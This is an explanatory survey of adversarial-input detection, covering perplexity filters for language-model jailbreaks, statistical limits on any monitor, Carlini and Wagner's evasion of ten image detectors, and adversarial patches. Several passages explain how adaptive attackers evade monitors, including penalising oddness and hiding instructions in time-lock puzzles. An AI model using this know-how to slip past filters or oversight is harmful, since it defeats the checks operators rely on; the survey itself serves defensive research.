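# Detecting adversarial inputs by how unnatural they look, and the shift to natural-looking attacks

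## What makes an input look unnatural, and how a monitor can tell

An adversarial input is one that someone has crafted to make a machine-learning system fail. Spammers produced some of the earliest in the early 2000s, when they padded their messages with innocent words so that learned spam filters would let them through. Later examples include photographs with changes too small to see, stickers that make a camera misread a road sign, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt a definition based only on the attacker's intention. Under that definition, even an untouched photograph can be adversarial if an attacker submitted it because the system gets it wrong.

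Many adversarial inputs look strange, and a system's operators can use this to detect them in three ways. A statistical test, known as out-of-distribution detection, scores how unusual each input is compared with the data the system normally receives. A classifier trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless inputs may respond to an input's oddness, its content, or a mixture that its developers cannot easily separate. People can also check inputs, as when a moderator reads reported messages or a guard watches a gate. Here, "monitor" refers only to the automatic checks. A monitor's detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a monitor, because one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but also flags every harmless input.

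### Four meanings of "natural"

An attacker who has to get past such checks wants the input to look natural, but researchers use that word for at least four properties. An input can be a real one with small changes, such as a photograph with every pixel slightly altered. It can be statistically likely, meaning a model of ordinary data gives it a score in the usual range. It can be unsuspicious, meaning a person who comes across it notices nothing wrong. Or it can preserve meaning, so that a reworded sentence makes the same request and a doctored picture shows the same face.

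An input can easily have one of these properties without the others. Shifting a whole image one pixel to the left is hardly noticeable, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images it is a large change by every standard pixel-by-pixel measure. A handwritten 7 with a thick line across it is still a 7, but anyone can see that somebody drew on it. A phishing email written from scratch may look ordinary, although there is no original to measure its distance from. The properties also have to be judged differently, since only a statistical test can determine whether an input is likely, only a person can judge whether it arouses suspicion, and often the attacker's own audience has to judge whether the meaning survived.

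Gilmer and colleagues built their paper around this dependence on the judge. They sort attackers by which inputs each may submit. The most restricted attacker must submit an input indistinguishable from a given original, while the least restricted may submit anything. Attackers in between have to keep some content or avoid suspicion. Gilmer and colleagues then go through concrete situations and ask who would be looking at the input.

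| Situation | Who or what inspects the input | What the attacker has to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match without a licence | Copyright-matching software, and viewers who want to see the match | A watchable match |
| Email spam | A spam filter, then the recipient | The advertisement |
| Malware | A statistical malware detector | A program that still does its damage |
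| A banned person entering a patrolled area | Face-recognition cameras, and guards who do not know the banned faces | A real-looking, mostly uncovered face |
| Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition | The phone alone | Nothing |

A video pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen because the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate the changes. A banned visitor trying to get past a face-recognition camera watched by guards has to look like a real person, but not like any particular one. Without guards, the visitor could wear a grotesque mask, as long as it fooled the camera. The software is the same in both cases, so the visitor has to look like a real person only because the guards are there.

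The paper also looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need a change that nobody could tell from the original, and found none. Well over fifty defence papers of the period nevertheless assumed something close to that restriction. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. To show how little the restriction protects, the paper tested a handwritten-digit classifier that was then the state of the art at withstanding small pixel changes by drawing a line across each digit at a random angle. The classifier made an error after a median of six queries.

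Either human perception or the payload limits the attacker in this scheme. A statistical test adds a different kind of limit, because it can accept or reject an input against the judgment of every reader.

### Why optimised inputs tend to look odd

Most automated attacks work by optimisation. The attacker chooses a measure of how close the system is to failing, and a program repeatedly changes the input to push that measure in the desired direction. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the standard objective for jailbreaks as finding the added text that makes a compliant answer as probable as possible. That objective does not reward text that a person might write. The same paper says that pursuing it alone produces prompts that are easy to detect because a language model assigns them very low probability.

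A rough count shows that almost all possible strings of tokens look unnatural. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, different strings of 20 tokens. Suppose the model has a perplexity of 30 on ordinary text (the formula follows below), so that at each position it is about as uncertain as it would be with 30 equally likely continuations. Then there are roughly 30²⁰, or about 10³⁰, typical strings, so only about one string in 10⁶⁰ resembles ordinary writing.

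If the strings that break a system were spread evenly through this space, nearly all of them would be gibberish, and a search with no preference for readable text would return gibberish. They are surely not spread evenly, since language models learned from ordinary text and respond to what it means. But gibberish strings outnumber readable ones by a factor of 10⁶⁰, so most of the strings that break a system could still be gibberish even if each readable string were far more likely to work.

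Similarly, most possible arrays of pixels look like static. Images used to attack classifiers often don't, because the attacker starts from a real photograph and makes only small changes.

### Measuring oddness in text and images

Perplexity is the usual score for text. For a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ] )

where each p is the probability that a language model gave to the token that actually came next. Take four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0025, its inverse is 400, and the fourth root of 400 is about 4.5, which is the perplexity. Replace the last token with one that the model thought had a chance of 1 in 100,000, and the perplexity jumps to about 53. Strings of tokens picked blindly from a vocabulary of 32,000 have an average perplexity of at least 32,000.

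A perplexity filter flags any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. A later section reports how such filters perform. One weakness is that perplexity is averaged over the whole text, so a long ordinary passage can mask a short unnatural one. For example, if 20 tokens with a perplexity of 3,000 are added to 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 30, the whole text has a perplexity of only about 48. Scoring short windows of the text separately avoids this dilution.

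For images, the nearest equivalent is a generative model that assigns a probability density to every possible picture. A monitor can flag pictures with low density, but this can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of image model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses, and then scored photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher density than the CIFAR-10 photographs, so a monitor that flagged low-density pictures would have missed them.

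A year later, the same group offered an explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), based on the difference between the most probable point and the region where samples fall. Their example is a bell-shaped distribution centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples almost never look like it because almost all of the probability lies in a thin shell around it. For an image of d numbers, the shell is √d standard deviations from the centre, or about 55 for a small colour picture of 3,072 numbers. This region is called the typical set, and the rule for its size justifies the count of 10³⁰ strings above.

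A monitor can flag inputs whose average negative log-probability is too far from the usual value in either direction. For text, the exponential of this average is the perplexity. Unusually low values matter because a page that repeats one word a thousand times is extremely predictable, yet people don't write such pages. The test still fails when inputs from a different distribution have a typical set that lies inside that of ordinary inputs, and a careful attacker would try to produce such inputs.

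Another family of tests uses the internal numbers, or features, that a classifier computes on the way to its answer. The monitor keeps a record of the features of training images and measures how far a new image's features lie from them. With the Mahalanobis distance, it takes the features h of the new image and the mean μ of each class, and computes

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where Σ describes how much the features normally vary in each direction, so that a departure counts for more where variation is rare. The smallest value over the classes, or its square root, is the score. A nearest-neighbour score dispenses with class means and uses the distance to the closest stored examples. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes both and adds a variant that tests whether the features fall inside stored boxes.

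No score in this family performs best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared a broad set of them across network types and training methods. The best type of score depended on the geometry of the learned features and on how much the new images differed from the training images. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, did well on small image collections but gave unstable results on the much larger ImageNet. Normalising the features largely restored its performance.

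*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the more basic objection that these scores only measure whether an input leads to unusual features. An input from a different source than the training data may well produce usual ones. If the network discards the information that distinguishes the two sources, no threshold can recover it. An attacker with access to the model's internals can exploit this by also optimising the input to produce usual features.

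### A limit on every monitor

Better scores would fix some of these failures, but a short proof shows that no score can exceed a certain limit.

Suppose that ordinary inputs follow a probability distribution P and attack inputs a distribution Q. A monitor that decides on the input alone amounts to a set A of inputs that it flags. Its false-positive rate is P(A), the probability that an ordinary input lands in A, and its detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap that any set can produce:

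TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A

Since the monitor's own set A is among the sets over which the maximum runs,

detection rate − false-positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q).

The distance is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. A monitor that makes some decisions at random can do no better, because its rates are averages over sets that all obey the same inequality. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies the bound to human and machine-written text and notes that it holds for any two distributions.

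*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) works through a case with student essays. If the total variation distance is 0.05 and the university tolerates false accusations in 1% of cases, no detector can catch more than 6% of the machine-written essays. To catch 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor needs a distance of at least 0.89. The bound is tight. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as stated in *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), the smallest achievable sum of the two error rates is exactly 1 − TV(P, Q). The test that achieves it flags every input that is more probable under Q than under P, so its designer has to know Q.

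If the attacker makes the distribution of attacks, Q, equal to the distribution of ordinary inputs, P, the distance between them is zero. Any monitor that tests only for unnaturalness then flags attacks exactly as often as it flags ordinary inputs.

P and Q are distributions over what the monitor observes, so the distance between them depends on what it gets to see. If the monitor also sees the model's answer or the account's history, where evidence can build up over many queries, that distance can grow but never shrink. The choice of observations can matter a lot even without an attacker. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, along with runtime checks meant to report trouble. When the environment changed, the checks missed half or more of the resulting failures in four of the five. The evidence was in execution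 records that the checks never examined. Adding checks on 32 relations among the recorded variables removed most of the misses, even when the researchers chose the relations at random.

It is also hard to know how close an attacker has come to the limit. If a classifier separates attacks from ordinary inputs with accuracy a, on an even mix of the two, then the distance is at least 2a − 1, so 90% accuracy proves a distance of at least 0.8. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the distance is small, since a better classifier might exist. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) shows that without assumptions about the distributions, no amount of sampling gives a useful guarantee that two of them are close. So when a monitor stops catching attacks, its operator cannot tell from that alone whether the attacks have become indistinguishable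 from ordinary inputs or the monitor is poor.

The bound also does not account for computing time. Attack inputs could differ greatly from ordinary ones in a way that takes too long to compute, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen. It constructs language models for which an attacker can easily make harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. The harmful instruction is hidden in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that anyone can make quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to open. The model has time to open the puzzle and find the instruction, but the filter does not. The proof depends on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, and the paper acknowledges that its model's behavior is contrived. The theorem therefore rules out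 a general guarantee for fast filters but does not establish how often such prompts exist for real systems.

### What it costs an attacker to look ordinary

To match ordinary inputs, an attacker must take the monitor into account, which makes the attack adaptive. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes non-adaptive from adaptive attackers in its study of AI agents that browse the web for a user. The non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and always uses the same default pop-up and landing page. The adaptive attacker may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the attack after each one. The paper cites earlier studies in which adaptive attackers bypassed 12 defences in one case and all eight tested in another, and notes that text-based defences had looked robust against fixed attacks.

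Gilmer and colleagues explain the difference by who moves first. An attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces inputs from a fixed distribution, so a defender can collect samples and train a detector on them. Once the procedure depends on the detector, there is no fixed distribution to learn. A high detection rate against earlier attacks is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will catch an attacker who has studied it.

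Adapting has a price, and one part of it is the need to satisfy two objectives together. In place of the attack loss alone, the attacker minimises a sum:

attack loss + λ × oddness penalty

The penalty, weighted by λ, might be the prompt's perplexity or the distance of its features from the normal range. Adding it can't improve the best achievable attack loss and usually worsens it, because the penalty steers the search away from gibberish strings that may break the system more effectively. With a small λ, the monitor still catches the attack, while with a large λ, the text reads well but may no longer work. How much attack strength is lost for a given gain in naturalness depends on the system and has to be measured experimentally. The 2026 jailbreak paper on manifold trajectory kinetics reports that adaptive attacks of this kind can reduce the detection rates of existing detectors to near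 zero.

Instead of making an odd input less odd, an attacker can search ordinary inputs for one that causes a failure, but this can take many tries. In the simplest version, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs unchanged until the system gets one wrong. If one ordinary input in 10,000 causes the failure, random search takes 10,000 tries on average. Half of all attackers would finish within about 6,900 tries, and one in twenty would still be looking after 30,000.

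Each input found by random search is ordinary, but the successful ones taken together do not follow P. They all lie in the set that breaks the system, which has a probability of 1/10,000 under P, so the total variation distance between their distribution and P is 0.9999. In principle, the limit on detection therefore allows an almost perfect monitor, one that flags exactly the inputs that cause the failure. Building it would require knowing in advance where the system fails, and anyone who knew that could repair the system instead. A test of oddness uses only a score for how unusual each input is. If failures are equally common among usual and unusual inputs, the successful inputs have the same distribution of scores as inputs drawn from P, so the total variation distance between the two score distributions is zero.

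### False alarms at scale

The rarity of attacks also helps attackers. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them attacks, and the monitor catches every attack. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless inputs, so about one alarm in eleven is real. At one minute per alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes about 18 hours. With a false-positive rate of 9%, the monitor flags about 90,000 harmless inputs, and about one alarm in 900 is real. Review then takes about 1,500 hours a day, or nearly 190 people working eight-hour shifts. An operator who skips the review and blocks every flagged input turns away about 90,000 harmless requests a day at the 9% rate.

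False-positive rates can also be misleadingly low when they are measured in an unchanging environment. Cao and colleagues tested a general-purpose monitor that learned the usual ranges of recorded variables from 20 normal runs of each program. In three of their task domains, it missed 5%, 18% and none of the failures, and it raised an alarm on at most 3% of runs in which nothing had changed. But when the environment changed without harming the program's performance, it raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of cases. An oddness test responds to anything new, and a service with real users constantly faces new conditions, such as a product launch or an influx of customers who write in another language.

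False alarms also affect some groups of users more than others. Garland applies the total variation bound to one group at a time and finds that a group's false-positive rate is at least the detection rate minus the distance between that group's ordinary inputs and the attacks. At a detection rate of 80%, a group at a distance of 0.3 gets false alarms on at least half of its ordinary inputs. His example is student writers, and he cites a study in which seven detectors misclassified 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. A perplexity filter would presumably also raise more false alarms for people who paste in source code or serial numbers.

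All this pushes an operator to set a threshold that few ordinary inputs exceed, and the higher the threshold, the easier it is for an attacker to stay below it. A prompt can pass a perplexity filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% without resembling ordinary text, as long as it is less surprising than the most surprising 0.1% of honest users' prompts.

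## Slightly altered images and the detectors built to find them

In 2013 and 2014, papers by Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their colleagues showed that a neural network may misclassify a picture after changes too small for people to notice. Other researchers tried to build classifiers that would label the altered pictures correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reported that none had succeeded and that many researchers had turned to detection instead. Detection looked easier because a detector only has to flag an altered picture, not work out what it originally showed. It has to be automatic because people cannot see the changes.

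Early attempts to detect adversarial images were encouraging. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them, from most to least. The weights on the later patterns were much larger for adversarial images than for real ones. Trained detectors flagged nearly every image made with the simple attacks of the time. Within about a year, seven papers proposed ten detectors, all based on the assumption that adversarial images differ measurably from real ones.

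### Four families of detector

Three of the ten detectors used a trained network. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues added an extra class, "adversarial", to a classifier and retrained it on attacked pictures. Zhitao Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell clean pictures from attacked ones. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues did the same but fed their network the values from the classifier's inner layers.

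Another three methods relied on principal components. One was Hendrycks and Gimpel's test. Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues built a classifier that used only the first few components, so changes to the rest had no effect. Xin Li and Fuxin Li analysed the components of inner-layer values and passed them through a chain of simple classifiers, any of which could reject the picture.

Two detectors compared distributions. Grosse's group used a test called maximum mean discrepancy to check whether a whole batch of pictures came from the same distribution as a clean batch. Reuben Feinman and colleagues estimated a density for each picture from the values h in the network's last hidden layer:

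density(x) = average of exp( −|h(x) − h(s)|² / σ² ) over training pictures s with the label that the network gave x

A picture far from all its supposed classmates gets a low density, and the detector flags it.

The remaining two disturbed the computation and looked for unstable results. Feinman's group ran the same picture many times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time (a technique called dropout), and flagged the picture if the answers varied. Li and Li blurred each picture before classifying it, hoping to remove the attacker's changes.

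### Carlini and Wagner's test of all ten

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors on two collections: MNIST, which has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs. Their attacker picks a wrong label t and looks for the nearest picture x′ to the original x that gets this label, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ measures how far the network's score for t falls short of its score for the best-scoring other label, and c sets the balance between the two goals. The distance ‖x′ − x‖, known as L2, is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Its average over successful attacks is the mean distortion. If a detector forces the attacker to accept more distortion, that increase is the price of evading it.

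They considered three attackers. The first does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The second knows everything about the detector, including its parameters, and adds a term for evading it to the objective. The third knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it but has no access to it, so this attacker trains a similar model on other data, attacks that model, and submits the results to the real detector.

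| Detector | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST: flags 98.5%. CIFAR-10: flags 70%, with 40% false positives | Always succeeds on MNIST; distortion rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST: 98% accuracy. CIFAR-10: same failure as the extra class | Always succeeds on MNIST; distortion rises to 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10: flags 81%, with 28% false positives | Defeats it; distortion rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
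| Late components (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Works on MNIST, finds no difference on CIFAR-10 | Evades it by changing only early components |
| First components only (Bhagoji) | No separate result | Needs less distortion than against an ordinary unprotected convolutional network |
| Components of inner layers (Li and Li) | First stage flags 62% on MNIST with 37% false positives, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with 40% | Not needed |
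| Batch test (Grosse) | Misses batches of 100 MNIST and 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | Not needed |
| Density (Feinman) | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: distortion rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout (Feinman) | Flags 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; distortion rises to 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blur (Li and Li) | Stops 80% of attacks that only just reach the wrong label | No extra distortion |

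By Carlini and Wagner's count, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against the unaware attacker. The batch test and Li and Li's chain of classifiers failed on both collections. The gap arose mainly because the original papers had mostly used quick methods such as the fast gradient sign attack, which its inventors designed to illustrate a property of neural networks rather than to produce the best possible adversarial images. Metzen's detector flagged 99% of pictures made with such methods.

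Hendrycks and Gimpel's result turned out to depend on a peculiarity of MNIST. The pixels around the edge of an MNIST image are almost always exactly zero, and the late principal components consist mostly of these pixels. A typical attack changes them slightly, which gives the late components weight that they practically never have in real digits. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such empty border, and the difference between attacked and unaltered images disappeared on them.

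Dropout flagged 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 made with the same method that the batch test failed to detect. Unless dropout also flagged most clean pictures, the distributions of clean and attacked pictures differed a great deal, so the total variation limit left plenty of room for detection as long as the attacker ignored the detector. The batch test was bad at finding that difference. Carlini and Wagner instead took its failure as evidence that statistical tests would not work without major changes.

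An attacker with full knowledge evaded every detector. By Carlini and Wagner's count, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. On MNIST, the density detector and dropout forced the largest increases in distortion, nearly doubling it, and people could begin to notice the changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the changes are spread evenly, a distortion of 2.05 changes each pixel of a digit by about 0.07, and one of 3.81 changes each by about 0.14. Carlini and Wagner report that dropout increased distortion about fivefold on CIFAR-10, but a distortion of 1.1, spread evenly, is only about 5 of the 255 brightness steps per colour value, and the pictures still looked unaltered.

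Carlini and Wagner first attacked the dropout detector with the objective that had worked against the trained networks, and it still flagged 60% of the results. An evaluation that stopped there would have reported a fairly strong detector. They found that the uncertainty score gave the optimiser poor guidance, so they instead looked for pictures that got the target label t from many fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

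Hiding the detector's parameters from the attacker did not help much. An attacker using a substitute model beat Grosse's extra-class detector 98% of the time at a mean distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when there was no defence. Against the dropout detector on MNIST, 90% of attacks carried over to the real model, and increasing the distortion by 15% raised this to 98%.

### Why density models disappoint

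The density detector failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of attacked pictures oddly had a higher density than their originals. Its crude estimate, which depends on distances in a single layer, may not explain the failure, because the generative models that rated house numbers above CIFAR-10 photographs are much more sophisticated and have a similar problem.

Nalisnick and colleagues measured the gap with Glow, a model that can compute its density exactly. They reported scores in bits per dimension, the average negative log-density per colour value, so a lower score means a more probable picture. The score was 3.386 for the CIFAR-10 pictures Glow was trained on, 3.464 for unseen CIFAR-10 pictures, and 2.389 for house numbers. Over the 3,072 values in a picture, the difference between the last two scores adds up to about 3,300 bits. Pictures of a single flat colour scored lowest, at 0.589. Averaging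 five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged.

The explanation they offer is that house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. For a distribution q with the same mean x₀ as the training distribution p, the expected advantage in log-density is approximately

½ · Tr[ H · (Σ_q − Σ_p) ]

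where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log-density at x₀, and Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariances of the two distributions. Near a peak, log-density curves downwards, so H is negative. If q also varies less than p, the product is positive, and pictures from q score higher on average. Nalisnick and colleagues could work this out fully only for a simplified version of Glow, but the prediction held up in a direct test. When they pulled the pixels of a picture towards mid-grey, its density went up.

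So a density threshold partly measures contrast, which anyone can change with an image editor. Attempts to fix this have had trouble with similar properties, such as brightness. A likelihood ratio compares a picture's density under two models, one of them trained on deliberately perturbed pictures, so that features common to both cancel out. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested this on pictures of house numbers at varying brightness. It reported the AUC, the probability that a random foreign picture gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. One version of the likelihood ratio had an AUC of 0.947 at normal brightness and 0.995 on very dark pictures, but fell well below chance, to 0.312, on very bright ones.

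### A good detector implies a good classifier

Carlini and Wagner had to break the detectors one at a time. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, found a way to judge claims about a detector's robustness without running an attack. He proved that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size e can use it to build a classifier robust to changes of size e/2.

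Here a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a picture x at distance e if it labels x itself correctly and if, for every picture within distance e of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects. The classifier has no option to reject. Given a possibly altered picture x̂, it works like this:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, return that label.
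2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all pictures within distance e/2 of x̂ for one that it does not reject, and return the label of that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance e, and an attacker has moved x by at most e/2 to get x̂. If step 1 returns a label, that label is correct, because x̂ lies within e of x and the detector never mislabels anything there. If the detector rejects x̂, the search in step 2 must find a picture the detector accepts, because x is one and lies within e/2 of x̂. If the search finds a different picture x′ first, its label is also correct, because x′ is within e/2 of x̂ and therefore within e of x. The classifier therefore labels x̂ correctly in both cases.

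The same argument appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at e/2 can be turned into a detector robust at e. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any picture within e/2 of it.

Step 2 makes the classifier too slow to use, because nobody knows how to search that region reliably when the detector is a neural network. Tramèr argues that the classifier is still relevant to what researchers can build, because a lack of computing power doesn't seem to be what limits robust classifiers. They can reach perfect robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones, which suggests a lack of data, and his construction requires no additional data. He concedes that nobody has shown that unlimited computation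 wouldn't help.

He then applied the result to 14 published detectors. For each, he added up the reported false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the ordinary classification error, and subtracted the total from 100% to get the claimed robust accuracy. He compared this with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a classifier far beyond the state of the art. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed 75% for a CIFAR-10 detector at an L2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. None of the 12 papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested only fixed attacks. One that did use adaptive attacks reported good results on MNIST at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could replace a 3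 with a real 8.

Results that come with mathematical proof are consistent with the theorem. The best certified classifier Tramèr cites had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

### Image detectors in 2025 and 2026

The early detectors now serve mainly as baselines, but the ideas behind them are still in use. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) revives the claim that adversarial images lie away from real ones and applies it to models that represent images and text in a shared space. The researchers argue mathematically that an attack increases an image's expected distance from randomly chosen clean images in that space. Their detector measures this with nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and an estimate of local dimension, and they report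 that it is reliable even under adaptive attacks.

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, a competing group, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), got weaker results from the same four scores, with average AUCs of 0.65 to 0.75 when they optimised attacks against each detector. Their own detector checks how strongly a picture matches a fixed set of general text descriptions. On CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of about 0.99 against a standard attack it had trained on, and 0.82 when the attack also targeted the detector. The ranking deserves some caution because they were comparing their own method with its rivals, but they also reported this drop for their own detector.

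Some recent evaluations still measure performance on fixed attacks. *FeatureLens* (2025) reports results for four, including how well a detector trained on one recognises the others. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) runs similar tests across datasets and attack methods, with a threshold set for 2% false positives. These tests show whether a detector generalises, which is useful against attackers who reuse old tools. *USAD* (2026) and *GraphRectify* (2026) include attacks that target the detector as well as the classifier.

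*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) gives the clearest recent figures on evasion. Its attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255, and each was aimed at the detector under test. At thresholds meant to flag about 5% of clean pictures, older scores such as the classifier's own confidence and a simplified Mahalanobis distance missed 97% to 100% of successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 0.0055, so the attacked pictures nearly always looked more normal than clean ones. A two-sided test, which also flags pictures that look too normal, might catch some of these until the attacker aimed for the middle of the normal range, as Carlini and Wagner did with the density detector.

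The new detector is a second copy of the classifier, trained on attacks designed to fool both networks. It flags an image when the copy gives the classifier's answer a low score. Across three image collections, 51% to 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the detector, so an attacker who could keep trying would need about two such attacks on average to get past it. Without training on these adaptive attacks, 99.8% got through on CIFAR-10. The improvement depended partly on the kind of change used in training. When the attacker was limited by L2 distance instead of the largest change to any one value, about 95% got through on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers, but only 38% on the third collection.

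By Tramèr's method, these figures amount to a robust accuracy of about 30% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best classifier in his comparison had 79% at half that distance, so the claim is believable. A much better detector also exists in principle, although it might be too slow to use and would reject more clean images.

Tramèr's theorem applies only when the size of a change obeys the triangle inequality, because the proof needs two changes of size e/2 to add up to at most e. Visible patches don't meet this condition. If an attacker sticks a patch on one corner of a picture and the search in step 2 changes a patch in the opposite corner, the result differs from the original in two places, and no single small patch covers both. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an excellent detector for plainly odd inputs.

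## From conspicuous patches to ordinary-looking ones

A patch is a picture that an attacker prints and places in a camera's view, for example on a shirt or a road sign. The attacker can alter the small area it covers as much as they like, so people can see the patch, unlike the faint changes that the detectors in the previous section had to find. The first patches were garish. Later ones look like ordinary decoration, which makes them less effective.

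### Why printed patches stand out

An attacker who edits a digital file controls every pixel that the classifier receives. One who prints a patch does not know how far away the camera will be, at what angle it will point, or what the light will be like. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dealt with part of this uncertainty by training a single patch p on many photographs at once. A program adjusted p to maximise

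average over x, l and t of log Pr(target class | A(p, x, l, t))

where A rotates or rescales the patch by t and pastes it into photograph x at location l. The resulting patch works in scenes that the attacker has never seen. In one demonstration, a classifier looked at a table with a banana on it and answered "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well.

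Fine detail disappears at a distance, and printing and lighting shift colours, so patterns that still work tend to be large and bold. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) notes that strong wearable patches often have high contrast, which makes them look less plausible. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which is about traffic signs, argues that choosing a patch's content, shape, size and position for maximum effect inevitably makes it conspicuous.

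Brown and colleagues also trained patches to look like a tie-dye peace sign, and these kept much of their effectiveness against the classifier. The researchers did not test whether the disguise fooled people. They pointed out that in many systems nobody checks every input, and that people who noticed a patch might take it for art.

### Finding a patch by its entropy

A monitor can search for the texture of a patch without knowing what the patch does. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, use Shannon entropy, which for the pixels in a small window is

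H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. With 256 brightness levels, H runs from 0 bits for a blank wall to 8 bits when every level is equally common. A black-and-white chessboard has only 1 bit, so contrast alone does not give a high score. The window has to contain many different values.

Patches from several attacks had a mean entropy at least about 30% higher than that of squares cut from ordinary photographs. Tarchoun and colleagues also tracked one patch's entropy during optimisation. The patch began as a uniform square, but its entropy soon passed the average for natural images and approached that of random noise. They suspect that a patch needs high entropy because it has to pack a lot of information into a small area, but say this still needs theoretical analysis.

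Their method, Jedi, slides a window across the picture and keeps the areas whose entropy exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean pictures and on the picture being checked. Jedi then drops scattered areas, which are mostly natural edges, and uses a small network to complete the rest into the likely shape of a patch. Finally, it paints over that shape with surrounding colours.

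This repairs the picture without flagging it. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a version that classifies the picture before and after the repair and flags it if the label changes, so a leafy tree triggers a flag only if painting over it changes the label.

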